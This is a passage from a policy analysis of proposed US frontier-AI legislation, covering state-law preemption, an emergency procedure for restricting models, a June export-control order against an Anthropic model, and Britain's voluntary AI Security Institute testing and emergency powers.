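Section 9 would still let states enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, which rests on public nuisance and unfair competition. The section's list of displaced subjects does not include whistleblower protection. It is less clear whether a state could ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's legislature first proposed. Such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, assessment or reporting, but one of the bill's exceptions is worded on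 the assumption that states will not impose duties governing how developers train or release models.

Trahan's revision, which would displace only weaker state laws, would remove most of this risk. Developers would then have to follow the strictest state's law as well as the federal one, which would be a burden if states asked for the same information in different forms. Congress could reduce that burden by making states accept a federal report that already contains the information their laws require.

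### Would section 8(l) have blocked the June order?

Section 8(l) would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would apply whenever an official acts "in whole or in substantial part" on that ground. An action that breaks the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once in the federal district court in Washington, DC.

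Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain or benefit from the models. A court that considered only the stated reason would uphold the letter, at least under section 8(l). Espionage also need not threaten harm on the scale the bill requires, so an official could sincerely fear diversion to a foreign military without believing that a catastrophe was near.

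A developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext. David Sacks's public remark about a "cyber weapon" would be useful evidence that officials were really worried about what the model could do. Courts usually accept an agency's stated reason, but in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected Commerce's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived.

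Even so, to use section 8(l), Anthropic would have had to argue that officials acted because they thought Fable 5 was catastrophically dangerous, while telling its customers that the bypass was minor. Section 8(l) would probably not have blocked the June order unless internal documents showed that fear of a catastrophe had played a substantial part.

As drafted, the rule gives officials an incentive to understate the danger. A Secretary who claims an imminent catastrophe must give written findings, offer a hearing and accept time limits, but one who claims a smaller or vaguer risk can send an export-control letter without doing any of this. Congress could correct this by applying the same basic procedure to any federal order that restricts general access to a frontier model, whatever the stated reason. The Commerce Department would keep its ordinary power to block particular foreign buyers.

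In a real emergency, however, a provisional order might lapse because the Secretary had not ruled in time. Section 8(l) would then stop the president from using IEEPA, and the FTC from seeking an injunction, on the ground of the same danger. The model could run until something changed, which strengthens the case for letting a judge extend an order.

Anthropic's AEGIS draft appears stricter. Baker Botts reports that the draft would bar every federal agency except Commerce from acting to suspend a model. That would protect developers better against an official who relabels an order, but it would also leave the government dependent on Commerce's willingness to go to court.

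### Who wants legislation

The sponsors of the main bills agree that Congress should act, but they disagree about how much existing law to displace. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Obernolte as wanting "clear rules of the road" for developers. The bill's summary presents uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

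Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the earlier draft would have displaced state laws for three years. The preemption in Section 9 of the July bill has no end date. Trahan's later revision would instead protect stronger state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

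Other Democrats want much more control. Representative Jayapal's plan would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress, Broadband Breakfast reports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review system is running. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026). A Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy, also supports new powers. She is one of the three members behind the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

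Anthropic supports a limited power to stop models. Just before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic would benefit from the limits in its own draft, which would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has argued for a single set of national rules.

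Safety groups mostly want legislation too, but they fear that a weak federal law would displace stronger ones. ARI, for example, campaigned against using SB 53 as the national standard. Roll Call quotes a safety group that thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

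According to Landes, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments from companies and presents AI as a competition with China. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But his administration was willing to use export controls when it was worried about one model. This approach gives officials wide discretion and leaves developers uncertain about what the government will do.

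Rozenshtein considered the legal basis for the June order plausible but concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the federal government meant to switch models on and off. That is the better view, because even a lawful power can be too loosely defined for repeated use.

### Britain's voluntary system

The UK has gone further than the United States in building expertise, but its testers cannot compel developers to cooperate. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, tests models by agreement with developers. A company can refuse access, limit what the testers see or release a model before they have finished, and the institute cannot fine it or order a delay.

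Voluntary access has produced results. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. It also lets researchers try new methods without needing a regulation for each one. But the access depends on the developer and, as the June order showed, on the developer's government. A British statute could not have restored the institute's access while US law forbade Anthropic to provide it.

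New legislation on false submissions would make a larger difference in Britain than in the United States, where 18 U.S.C. 1001 already covers lies told to CAISI. The nearest British offence, in section 5 of the Perjury Act 1911, covers knowingly false statements in documents that an Act of Parliament requires or authorises someone to make. A voluntary answer to the institute probably falls outside it. Fraud law might apply, but prosecutors would have to prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss of money or property. If Parliament required developers to file safety reports, the existing 1911 offence would cover lies in them.

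Britain also has a general emergency power in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make regulations under the Act if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security and existing law may not be enough. The regulations last up to 30 days, and lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers could perhaps use the Act to stop a dangerous model, and its limits are better than those in the June letter.

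The government did not use the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic. Parliament instead passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. A British government with a secure majority can therefore legislate much faster than a divided Congress, which weakens the argument for interpreting existing powers broadly in Britain. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

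A British halt order would also cover less. It could stop Google DeepMind's work in London and make foreign companies block British users, but it could not stop an internal test on servers in California.
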